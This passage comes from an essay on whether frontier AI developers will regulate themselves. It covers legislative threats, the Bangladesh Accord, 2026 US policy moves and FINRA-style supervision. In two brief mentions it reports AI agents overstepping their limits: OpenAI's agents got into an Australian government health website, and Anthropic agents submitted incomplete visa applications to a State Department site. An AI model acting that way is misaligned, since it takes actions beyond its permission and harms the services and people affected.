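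In a commentary on the proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress could abolish the state laws at once, while the tests and auditors meant to replace them would take years to build. In the meantime, developers would face neither set of rules. Anthropic's rival proposal is much stricter because it would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

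### Whether the public ends up worse off

The public can gain from self-regulation even when it stops a law that would have been stricter. In the example above, consumers end up with 7, but would have had only 6 if they had fought firms that offered nothing. Maxwell and colleagues prove that this gain holds generally in their model, as long as lobbying by one side doesn't greatly change how well the other side's lobbying works. But the gain is relative to an expensive political fight that also produces too little pollution control. Consumers are numerous and tend to leave the lobbying to each other, so the law would have been weaker than it should be, and self-regulation can be even weaker.

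Two assumptions in the proof fit AI developers badly. The first is that firms can't withdraw their voluntary cuts, but Anthropic dropped its pause pledge after less than two and a half years. If consumers accept 7 a year and the firms stop after two years, consumers have gained 14 and must start organising again. The second is that the public sees exactly how much firms have done. Factories had to report their releases, but nobody outside an AI company can easily tell whether it ran its safety tests properly.

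Experiments suggest that people may accept self-regulation that is too weak. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested how voters, activists and government officials reacted to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This supports the premise that self-regulation can avert a law. The stronger effect of full participation also means that a safety body without Meta would protect its members less well against legislation, so they have a reason to recruit Meta.

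The objection therefore applies to promises that firms can quietly abandon, but much less to a body that inspects its members, publishes the results and makes leaving expensive, because such a body would give the public something it could check.

### Laws already in force

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A safety body can't prevent a law that already exists, but it could influence how regulators interpret it.

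California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI says these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 share common requirements. The penalties are small for companies of this size, and OpenAI has asked Congress to copy the rules, which suggests it does not expect them to hurt it.

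### Laws that may come

Australia announced the broadest new plan on 10 November 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier developers:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
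- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these with "significant penalties". The government has not yet published a bill, a starting date, the size of the penalties or a definition of the companies it means to cover.

On the same day, the government released recommendations from a review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. The planned duties would bind every frontier developer operating in Australia, including those whose agents were not involved. This broad scope is better evidence of common fate than the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, although a parliamentary committee had already recommended similar duties in October.

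Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of a large federal AI bill in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and independent audits every six months for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million, a far more serious deterrent than California's. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

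The two then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven other bills had passed the House Science Committee by September but none had reached the floor.

The November midterm elections changed the outlook for AI regulation. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

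The White House wants a national standard too, but a "minimally burdensome" one. In March, Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported that the administration had asked Congress to override state laws it considers too burdensome. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explained that the push for federal pre-emption rests on an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which Congress has passed into law.

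These are rough guesses at the legislative threat over the next two years:

| Where | Chance of a new law on frontier AI | Chance of one strict enough to block releases or limit pace |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 75% | 15% |
| At least one more American state | 90% | 10% |
| US Congress | 35% | 10% |

Most of the laws in the middle column would require disclosure, audits and incident reports, which the leading companies largely accept, so the column is less alarming for developers than it looks. The argument's second premise, that the law would cost more than self-regulation, is therefore doubtful for these laws. The premise is much more plausible for laws that could keep a finished model off the market, but these are unlikely for now. If such a law had a 10 per cent chance of passing and would cost a firm 10, the firm would pay at most 1 to avoid it.

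The present threat could therefore support common rules on testing and reporting, but it is too weak to explain why a developer would accept a strict pacing rule. Another serious accident could quickly raise the figures in the last column, and developers that expect one may already be acting on higher figures.

### Whether existing laws help or hinder a collective body

Laws already in force remove part of the motive for a safety body, since its members can no longer hope to avoid them. But SB 53 leaves each developer to decide which tests its framework contains and which results would delay a release, questions that a collective body would settle for its members.

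The law also reduces the added cost of joining. Suppose a common rule costs 5 to follow, and 4 of that goes to precautions the law already requires. Outsiders must also spend the 4, so members spend only 1 more than outsiders. This makes free riding less attractive without the body having to do anything.

SB 53 could help enforce the body's rules, because it penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If members copied the common rules into their frameworks, California's attorney general could take action against a member that broke them. A $1 million penalty would not deter a company that gained $100 million by skipping a test, but a public finding against it might worry its customers. The member could also avoid a penalty by revising its framework before breaking the rule, though it would have to publish and explain the change.

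Federal pre-emption could weaken developers' incentive to regulate themselves, depending on its form. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If Congress combined this bar with modest federal rules, developers would no longer have to worry about stricter state rules in these areas and would have less reason to adopt strict rules of their own.

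In November Trahan instead proposed a federal floor, which would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Under a federal floor, developers that formed a weak safety body would still risk a tougher law in California or New York.

The industry prefers a single standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that differing state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, thought catastrophic risks were a matter for the federal government but objected to freezing state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. He plans to reintroduce a bill in the coming session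 that would require AI companies in Utah to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

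## What happens when the state is weak, divided or unwilling

A legislative threat works only if firms believe that the government could carry it out and might choose to. State capacity is a government's ability to make and enforce a rule. It requires officials who understand the technology well enough to write a sensible rule, enough staff to check compliance, and the legal power to act against a firm that refuses to comply. A government can have the capacity to regulate without the willingness, or the willingness without the capacity. For example, it may want to regulate but employ nobody who can judge a safety test.

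Whether a government is weak or unwilling matters to a firm that looks ahead. Suppose a restriction would cost a developer 10 units. A weak government is 80 per cent likely to attempt it but has only a 10 per cent chance of enforcing it. An unwilling government is 10 per cent likely to attempt it but has an 80 per cent chance of enforcing it. The expected cost is 0.8 in both cases. A serious accident could make the unwilling government 80 per cent likely to act within days, which would raise the expected cost to 6.4. Even if the weak government became certain to act, the expected cost would rise only to 1 until it had hired inspectors and acquired new powers.

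The United States looks more like the second government, though its capacity is uneven. It has strong legal powers over exports, but its testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is less well equipped. Industry insiders worry that the office lacks the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly, according to ETV Bharat. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, an unsigned online guide, lists testing agreements with five developers but notes that all are voluntary and that the office has no statutory power to compel a test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeats the company's call for the government to strengthen the office.

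### Two rival claims

One view is that firms make their own rules when a weak state does not. Firms also suffer when nobody keeps order, so the less a government does to keep it, the more reason they have to do so themselves. The rival view is that firms bind themselves only where a government could step in if they didn't, so self-regulation is weak or absent under a weak state.

Political scientists call the condition in the second view the "shadow of hierarchy". Private parties negotiate freely, but they know that a government can impose a result on them. The idea resembles the economists' model of pre-emption, but it also covers the period after firms have signed, when the possibility of intervention gives them a reason to keep the agreement.

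Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in Europe's plastics and paper industries. In 2000, while the European Commission was considering whether to regulate PVC, a plastic that environmental groups had long campaigned against, its makers signed a ten-year commitment to recycle more of it and phase out some additives. Héritier and Eckert found that the prospect of legislation was important in getting industry to act, along with pressure from campaigners and the market. But because the European Union is a capable legislator, these cases provide little evidence about what firms do when the government can't act.

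In *Governance Without a State*, Börzel and Risse (2010) argue that countries with the weakest governments need private help the most but put the least pressure on firms to provide it. They also argue that other pressures can substitute for pressure from the state. Foreign governments and international organisations can press firms to act, a multinational company may have to answer to the law of its home country, and customers may punish a brand with a bad reputation. Firms may also fear disorder so severe that they can't do business. In 2002, for instance, the mining company Anglo American began offering HIV drugs to its South African workers while the national government was still resisting a public programme.

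Anglo American could act alone because it treated its own employees and gained from their health. A developer that pays for safety tests shares much of the benefit with the public and its rivals, so it needs more reason to act than fear of disorder. The question is therefore whether a substitute for the state can make competitors pay for precautions that mostly protect other people.

### The Bangladesh Accord

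The garment industry provides the best evidence that it can. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside.

Bangladesh had little capacity to prevent this. Human Rights Watch reported that in 2012 the government had 18 inspectors and assistants for roughly 100,000 factories in the Dhaka district. The government may also have been unwilling, since garments earned most of the country's export income and many members of parliament owned factories.

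Unions and campaigners had already offered Western clothing brands a chance to fill the gap with a fire-safety agreement that would take effect once four companies signed. By the end of 2012 only two had signed, PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo. Three weeks after Rana Plaza, dozens of brands signed the agreement's successor, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and more than 200 eventually joined.

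The Accord was a five-year contract between the brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, together with Bangladeshi unions. It worked as follows:

1. Brands named the factories that supplied them. Independent engineers inspected the buildings, wiring and fire exits, and published the results.
2. Each factory received a repair plan with deadlines. The brands had to make sure that it could afford the work, for example through loans or better prices.
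3. A factory that refused to make repairs lost the business of every brand in the Accord.
4. A union that thought a brand was breaking the contract could complain to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration.

By the autumn of 2014 the engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. The programme grew to cover about 1,600 factories and two million workers. By 2020 factories had fixed more than 90 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections, by the Accord's own count, though many missed their original deadlines by years. The Accord published its findings for each factory, so workers and journalists could check them.

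Repairs are easier to count than the deaths they prevent. The inspections also did not then cover boilers, and in 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory under the Accord and killed 13 people. Still, factories in the government's inspection programme made repairs much more slowly. The comparison somewhat favours the Accord, because the government was left with smaller factories that had less money and no well-known customers, but the difference was large.

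In 2016 the unions used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had neither pressed their suppliers hard enough to make repairs nor ensured that the suppliers could pay for them. Both brands kept their names secret and settled before any arbitrator ruled on whether they had broken the contract. The second agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories. That is only about $13,000 per factory, so the case probably mattered more as a warning to other brands than as a source of money.

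### What replaced the state

The Accord got factories to make repairs mainly through the brands' power as buyers. A hypothetical factory might have annual sales of $10 million, including $6 million to brands in the Accord, and a profit margin of 5 per cent. Losing those brands would cost it $300,000 a year, or $1.5 million over five years, so it would pay for $500,000 of repairs even without government inspections. If only one brand with $1 million of orders threatened to leave, the factory would risk losing only $250,000 over five years and might refuse to make the repairs.

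The unions' role helps explain why the brands themselves complied, which buyers' power does not. The brands had an interest in cheap clothes and might have quietly let the deadlines slip. The unions were parties to the contract with a different interest, and they had the legal standing to complain and half the votes on the committee that ran the programme. In an agreement among competitors alone, each firm may overlook a rival's breach in the hope that the rival will overlook its own.

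Foreign courts could enforce the contract. Under the 1958 New York Convention, courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards made abroad, so if a Swedish or German brand had ignored an award, a court in its home country could have seized its assets. Foreign governments also applied pressure. The United States suspended Bangladesh's trade preferences two months after the collapse.

The Accord is therefore strong evidence that private rules can work where the *local* state is weak, but much weaker evidence that they can work without any state, because the brands were headquartered in countries with effective courts.

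Although Bangladesh's government couldn't inspect its own factories, it was still able to remove the Accord's inspectors. A factory that the Accord had penalised went to court, and in 2018 the High Court set a date for the Accord to stop operating in the country. After two years of legal dispute and negotiation, the Accord handed its inspections to a new council that includes factory owners as well as brands and unions.

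AI developers have no counterpart to the brands, which policed their suppliers. In a binding safety body for AI, developers would police themselves and each other. Large customers could in principle take the brands' place, though they would find it harder to drop a supplier. Banks buy a great deal of AI and fear cyberattacks, so they might refuse any model that had not passed a common test. A brand could drop one of 1,600 factories with little effect on its business, but a bank that gave up the best model would have only a few alternatives, and its rivals might keep using that model.

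### Improvised restrictions in June 2026

The American government has effective courts and many legal powers, so its difficulty with AI has mostly been one of willingness. It changed course several times in 2026:

| When | Step | What it would require | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Executive order | Review of new models before release, if the developer agrees | None |
| June | Export controls on Anthropic | No access to its best models for foreign nationals | Fines or prosecution under export law |
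| July | Bessent plan | Vetting of models by a regulator under federal supervision | Undecided |
| September | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Common rules on tests, incident reports and auditors | None published |
| 29 September | White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | First steps by the end of December and January | None announced |

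The order of 1 June set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI published its proposal for a federal law the next day.

The government then acted much more forcefully. The hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, and in June the government used export controls to block foreign nationals from the company's best models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reports that Anthropic responded by temporarily disabling two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies complained that the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had found.

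The episode shows that the government could stop a frontier model within weeks, without a new law, but it is poor evidence that the government could supervise such models well. Export controls govern who may use a product and are poorly suited to judging whether a developer has tested it properly. The companies had no published standard to meet, so they couldn't know in advance what would satisfy officials.

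Such unpredictability can make firms want a regulator. Suppose each new model has a 20 per cent chance of a government intervention that costs its developer $500 million in lost sales. A developer would then pay up to $100 million per model for a test whose result the government promised to respect. Firms would be paying for the government to behave more consistently, rather than to keep it away as in the pre-emption model.

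### The Bessent plan

By July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan that might have provided this. It would have created an independent AI regulator that reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA, which regulates brokers, does. People familiar with the plan told reporters that it would give technology companies and Wall Street a larger joint role in setting safety standards. The banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and the developers wanted an end to the improvised restrictions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a similar design the same week.

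The plan left its most important features undecided. Claims Journal noted that nobody had decided which tests the regulator would run, how it would raise money, or what the SEC would do. The SEC also had less power over OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private, than over a listed company. A president can direct agencies to use powers they already have, but only Congress could make membership compulsory for AI developers, as it is for brokers. A body created by executive order would probably have had to rely on export controls or government contracts to compel developers.

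Officials disagreed about the direction as well as the details. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. A strong new Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had just caused AI-related shares to fall, which made officials hurry to give the industry clearer rules. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whom Trump still consulted, drew the opposite lesson, that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through efforts to require government approval of models.

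A draft executive order followed and then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to another account, mentioned earlier, it stalled because Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly objected. Both explanations could be true, since officials who already disliked the plan could have cited those objections to argue against it.

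A divided government can thus be as passive as a weak one, even when it has enough power to act. If three offices must approve a plan and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of doing so, the plan has only a 22 per cent chance of being approved. But a single office had been able to impose export controls in June, so developers faced a government that could easily restrict one model but struggled to agree on a system for all models.

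### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

After the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government became more involved, 李佳 reports. The three already had a working group, which had met several times since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Sam Altman said publicly that he would welcome a federal framework, but that the leading laboratories had to form a standards body even without government support. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

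Nine days later The Information reported the provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the hope of a launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The planned authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- accredit independent auditors.

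The working group had not decided whether the authority would also test models itself. Some members wanted it to supplement the government's tests because they doubted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the resources to test such complex models. Such testing would be an attempt to make up for missing state capacity. It might well help with expertise and staff, since the companies can pay more than a government office and already employ many of the people who understand the tests.

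Legal power is much harder to replace. The membership rules were unsettled, and Stan noted that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers. They could still write fines and inspection rights into a contract. But a private authority couldn't guarantee that the government would accept its verdict, so passing its tests would not protect a developer from another order like the one in June. The version without federal oversight therefore lacks much of what made the original plan attractive to the companies.

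The companies may be choosing leaders to reassure the government. Candidates for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the government's testing office, were possible scientific advisers. ETV Bharat wrote that the companies had approached Krishnan about the top job, while 李佳 relayed that they had not formally approached some of the people on the list.

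There is no good evidence that the authority had launched by early December 2026. One news aggregator reported a launch in October, but better sources have not confirmed it. The authority still seems more likely than not to open in the first half of 2027, because three companies with large budgets have spent months on it. Opening would not show that it can penalise those companies. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public worry without solving the problem.

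### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed a one-page agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitor its models during training and use, for dangers such as chemical weapons and unintended hacking;
- give an internal team the job of making sure that the monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it;
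- assign an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also promised to meet and develop common standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law might later make sense. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to take them, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

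The White House attracted Meta and Nvidia, both critics of the three leading laboratories' plans, to its accord. They could accept it because it leaves each company in charge of its own controls. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had been saying all along. Companies don't have to meet a common threshold before releasing a model, and each chooses its own auditor.

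The administration announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said an earlier congressional plan for AI was obsolete and consensus was elusive. The accord is a public pledge, and the main pressure to keep it comes from the president's attention.

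That attention can move elsewhere. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety promises from many of the same companies. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and only some clearly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Silence doesn't prove that a company dropped its precautions, and earlier reporting had found real progress on security and on testing by simulated attackers. But the pledges to Biden evidently gave the companies little reason to reassure the public after Trump's win.

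### The deadlines of 3 December

The administration has since tried to make the accord more specific. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to report, until around 1 February 2027.

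On 3 December members of the task force met the companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. CNA quotes the White House statement, which sets these dates:

| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

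The dates are an improvement because they let outsiders notice some failures. On 1 January anyone can ask a company which auditor it hired, whereas the September text set no deadline for hiring one. But meeting the deadlines is little evidence of quality, since a company could do so by appointing an undemanding auditor, adopting standards it already satisfied, and holding a single board meeting. The published statement mentions no consequence for a company that misses them all.

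Existing law may supply some of the missing penalty. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that publicly announced controls but didn't operate them might face a charge of deception. Private parties may also sue, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. Courts could give force to a private promise in these cases, as foreign courts could for the Bangladesh Accord. But the Bangladesh Accord gave unions the right to bring a case when a signatory fell short, and the White House accord gives nobody that right.

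### What the American sequence suggests

The laboratories' behaviour gives some support to the gap-filling claim. They kept working on a standards body after the federal plan stalled, and they are prepared to pay for expertise that the government lacks. But their working group began meeting in July, while the Bessent plan was still active, so the project didn't begin as a response to a gap in government. The laboratories had also asked for federal oversight first, which they are unlikely to have done if they expected to do just as well without the state.

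The rival claim, that firms accept binding rules mainly when a government seems ready to act, is a better, though rough, fit for the content of the rules. In June, when officials were restricting individual models, the companies wanted a regulator with federal authority. By late September the pressure had eased, and the only agreement anyone had signed contained no penalty. The government still had the same powers but had become less willing to use them.

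Six months in one country is too little evidence to settle the matter. The Hugging Face attack in July gave the developers a separate reason to cooperate, and politicians may have delayed because of November's elections. The companies may also have preferred a federal regulator because it would bind Meta and smaller competitors, regardless of what they feared from officials.

The sequence suggests that an unwilling government can still bring more companies into an agreement. Three laboratories negotiated for months without recruiting Meta, and one White House meeting added Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The tradeoff was a text that imposed few obligations on them. To get both wide membership and strict rules, a government would have to offer more than an invitation, for example by exempting a developer from improvised restrictions if it submitted to a common test.

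Clayton's task force could provide a better test of the two claims. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported that on 17 October he said Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and that he said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. As an example, he cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. If the laboratories write strong reporting rules while compulsory ones look likely, and let them weaken if the task force recommends nothing, the case for the shadow of hierarchy will be much stronger. If they adopt strict rules after the government has plainly lost interest, the gap-filling claim will have more support than it has now.

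## Self-regulation under a supervising agency

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no government agency above it and no legal power to stop a member from leaving. Congress has avoided this weakness in several other industries through supervised self-regulation, in which a government agency can approve, change or overturn a private body's rules and penalties. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives securities, futures trading, electricity and horse racing as examples.

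A strong agency changes the bargain in four ways:

- The law can require every firm to belong.
- The agency approves each rule, which gives the rule legal force and makes it harder for the largest firms to write it in their own favour.
- A firm that thinks its rivals have treated it unfairly can appeal to the agency.
- If the private body does too little, the agency can act itself.

Compulsory membership makes fines a much stronger deterrent. In the example at the start, a developer that skipped a test could escape a $1 billion fine by resigning, which would cost it $20 million. If resigning meant losing a business worth $10 billion, the developer would pay the fine instead. With a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, its expected penalty would rise from $10 million to $500 million.

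### How FINRA works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised American brokers lightly at first. Frazier (2026) recounts in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that a 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and that a later law extended this approach to brokers who traded elsewhere. William Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that the government would keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review self-regulators' rules and penalties and to rewrite the rules.

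FINRA dates from 2007, when the brokers' own association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It works as follows:

1. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public applies to join, and its brokers must register and pass examinations. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees pay for most of its work.
2. A board of at least 22 people oversees the organisation. According to FINRA, ten seats go to the industry, eleven to the public and one to the chief executive. Public members may not have a material business relationship with a broker.
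3. FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. This can take 45 days, or up to 240 for a contested rule.
4. Examiners inspect each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often.
5. FINRA can fine a firm that breaks the rules, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. It can also bar an individual from the industry.
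6. The accused can ask for a hearing, then appeal to a council within FINRA, to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The board can grow to 25 members, and FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) reserves any extra seats for the public. It also reserves some industry seats for small and mid-sized firms, so the biggest brokers can't fill them all. A similar rule for AI would address part of Cohere's complaint that the leading developers want to write rules for everyone else.

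### The enforcement record

FINRA's *Key Statistics* record between 610 and 808 new disciplinary actions a year from 2020 to 2024. Over those five years, FINRA ordered about $402 million in fines and disgorgement (the surrender of improper profits), expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 individuals.

FINRA can expel a small broker without much disruption because the customers can go to another. A body for AI would have perhaps six members, and expelling one could cut off millions of users and thousands of businesses. It would therefore need penalties it would be willing to impose. Thomas suggests licensing individuals, a power similar to one FINRA has. Each developer would have safety officers who sign off on its tests, and the body could license them. Signing a false report could then end an officer's career without putting the company out of business.

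The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found that disciplinary actions fell 22 per cent in 2025, from 552 to 431. Fines nevertheless rose from $59 million to $75 million, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports. The 2025 total includes a $26 million fine on two companies of the broker Robinhood. Without it, fines would have fallen by 15 per cent, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. Fewer cases could mean better behaviour or weaker policing, and we can't tell which from the totals.

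### What critics say about FINRA

Critics have accused FINRA of going easy on large firms. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Kahn also describes a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it applied the label to none, though the consultants thought at least 13 firms deserved it.

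Executives at small brokerages have the opposite complaint. They have told InvestmentNews for years that FINRA targets their firms because they lack the money and influence to fight back. Both complaints could be true, since a regulator that wants a steady supply of cases can win them more easily against weak opponents.

FINRA's worst failures involved fraud that it didn't catch. Bernard Madoff ran his fraudulent investment scheme for decades, and for most of that time he was registered only as a broker, so FINRA and its predecessor had authority over him. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, notes that FINRA also mishandled five credible tips about Allen Stanford's fraud, one of them from the SEC. It adds that leaving inspections to a private body can weaken the supervising agency, which loses touch with the industry. The SEC had a poor record on Madoff too,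 so direct regulation might not have caught him.

Peirce objects in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that FINRA no longer answers to the industry, as a true self-regulatory organization would, and doesn't answer to the public the way a government agency does. An AI body with a majority of independent directors would face the same objection, because the majority would make it harder for developers to control the body without giving voters the power to remove those directors.

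### Why an industry body enforces lightly

An industry body may enforce too lightly even if its staff are honest and competent, because strict enforcement can reduce its members' earnings, as DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) show in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*.

In their model, a client hires an agent to make an investment. The client can't see how it turned out, so the agent can falsely report a bad result and keep the difference. The client can deter this with a penalty for lying, which works only if somebody investigates often enough, or by giving the agent such a large share of any good result that the agent gains nothing by lying. When investigations are rare, clients have to offer the larger share. A self-regulatory body that wants to maximise its members' income therefore investigates less often than clients would like. It doesn't stop investigating altogether, because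 some clients would then take their money elsewhere.

The government can add its own investigations after seeing what the private body has done, but they cost more. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, model this as a game with three choices for each side. In their main version, the low level means investigating 32 per cent of reported bad results and the high level means 67 per cent. An investigation costs the government four times as much as it costs the private body. The table compares the outcomes when the government can't act with those when it gives its best response. The first number in each pair is the body's payoff, and the second is the government's, which represents the benefit to clients.

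| Private body's level | Payoffs if the government can't act | Government's best response | Payoffs after that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | Add high | 8, 6 |
| Low | 17, 7 | Add low | 10, 9 |
| High | 11, 13 | Add nothing | 11, 13 |

Without a government, the body chooses the low level of investigation and earns 17, while clients get 7. With a government, the low level would earn the body only 10, because the government would add investigations of its own to raise what clients get from 7 to 9. If the body chooses the high level, the government has no reason to add any, and the body earns 11. So the body chooses the high level, clients get 13, and the government never has to investigate.

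But the threat has to be very credible. Suppose the government responds to a lax body only with probability *q*. The body then earns 17(1 − *q*) + 10*q* from the low level, which is less than 11 only if *q* exceeds 6/7, or about 86 per cent. An administration as divided as the American one was in 2026 would probably be much less likely than that to respond. The government also gains only 2 by responding, so a modest political downside could deter it.

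Van Koten and Ortmann tested the model on 168 people in a Prague laboratory. They told participants the payoffs and had them play ten rounds as the private body or the government. By the last rounds, 50 to 60 per cent of pairs reached the predicted outcome, whereas random choices would have produced it 11 per cent of the time in the three-choice games. Those playing the government nearly always chose their best response by the end, but those playing the private body often failed to anticipate it. Van Koten and Ortmann conclude that the experiment supports the theory, which seems too favourable a reading when 40 to 50 per cent of pairs did not reach the predicted outcome. The experiment also tested whether people can reason through the game, not whether real industry bodies have these incentives.

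The problem could be worse for AI. In the model, a lax body loses clients, which limits how lax it will be. But the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may never have bought anything from the developer, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. An AI body would therefore have less reason than the one in the model to investigate on its own initiative, and would depend more on the agency's threat.

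*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, a later paper by the same three economists (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), describes another drawback. An industry body's investigations can crowd out the penalties that clients impose by avoiding agents with a bad reputation, and clients may end up worse off. Similarly, a bank that currently examines an AI model itself might settle for the body's certificate, even if the body's tests were less thorough than the bank's.

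### Electricity before and after the 2003 blackout

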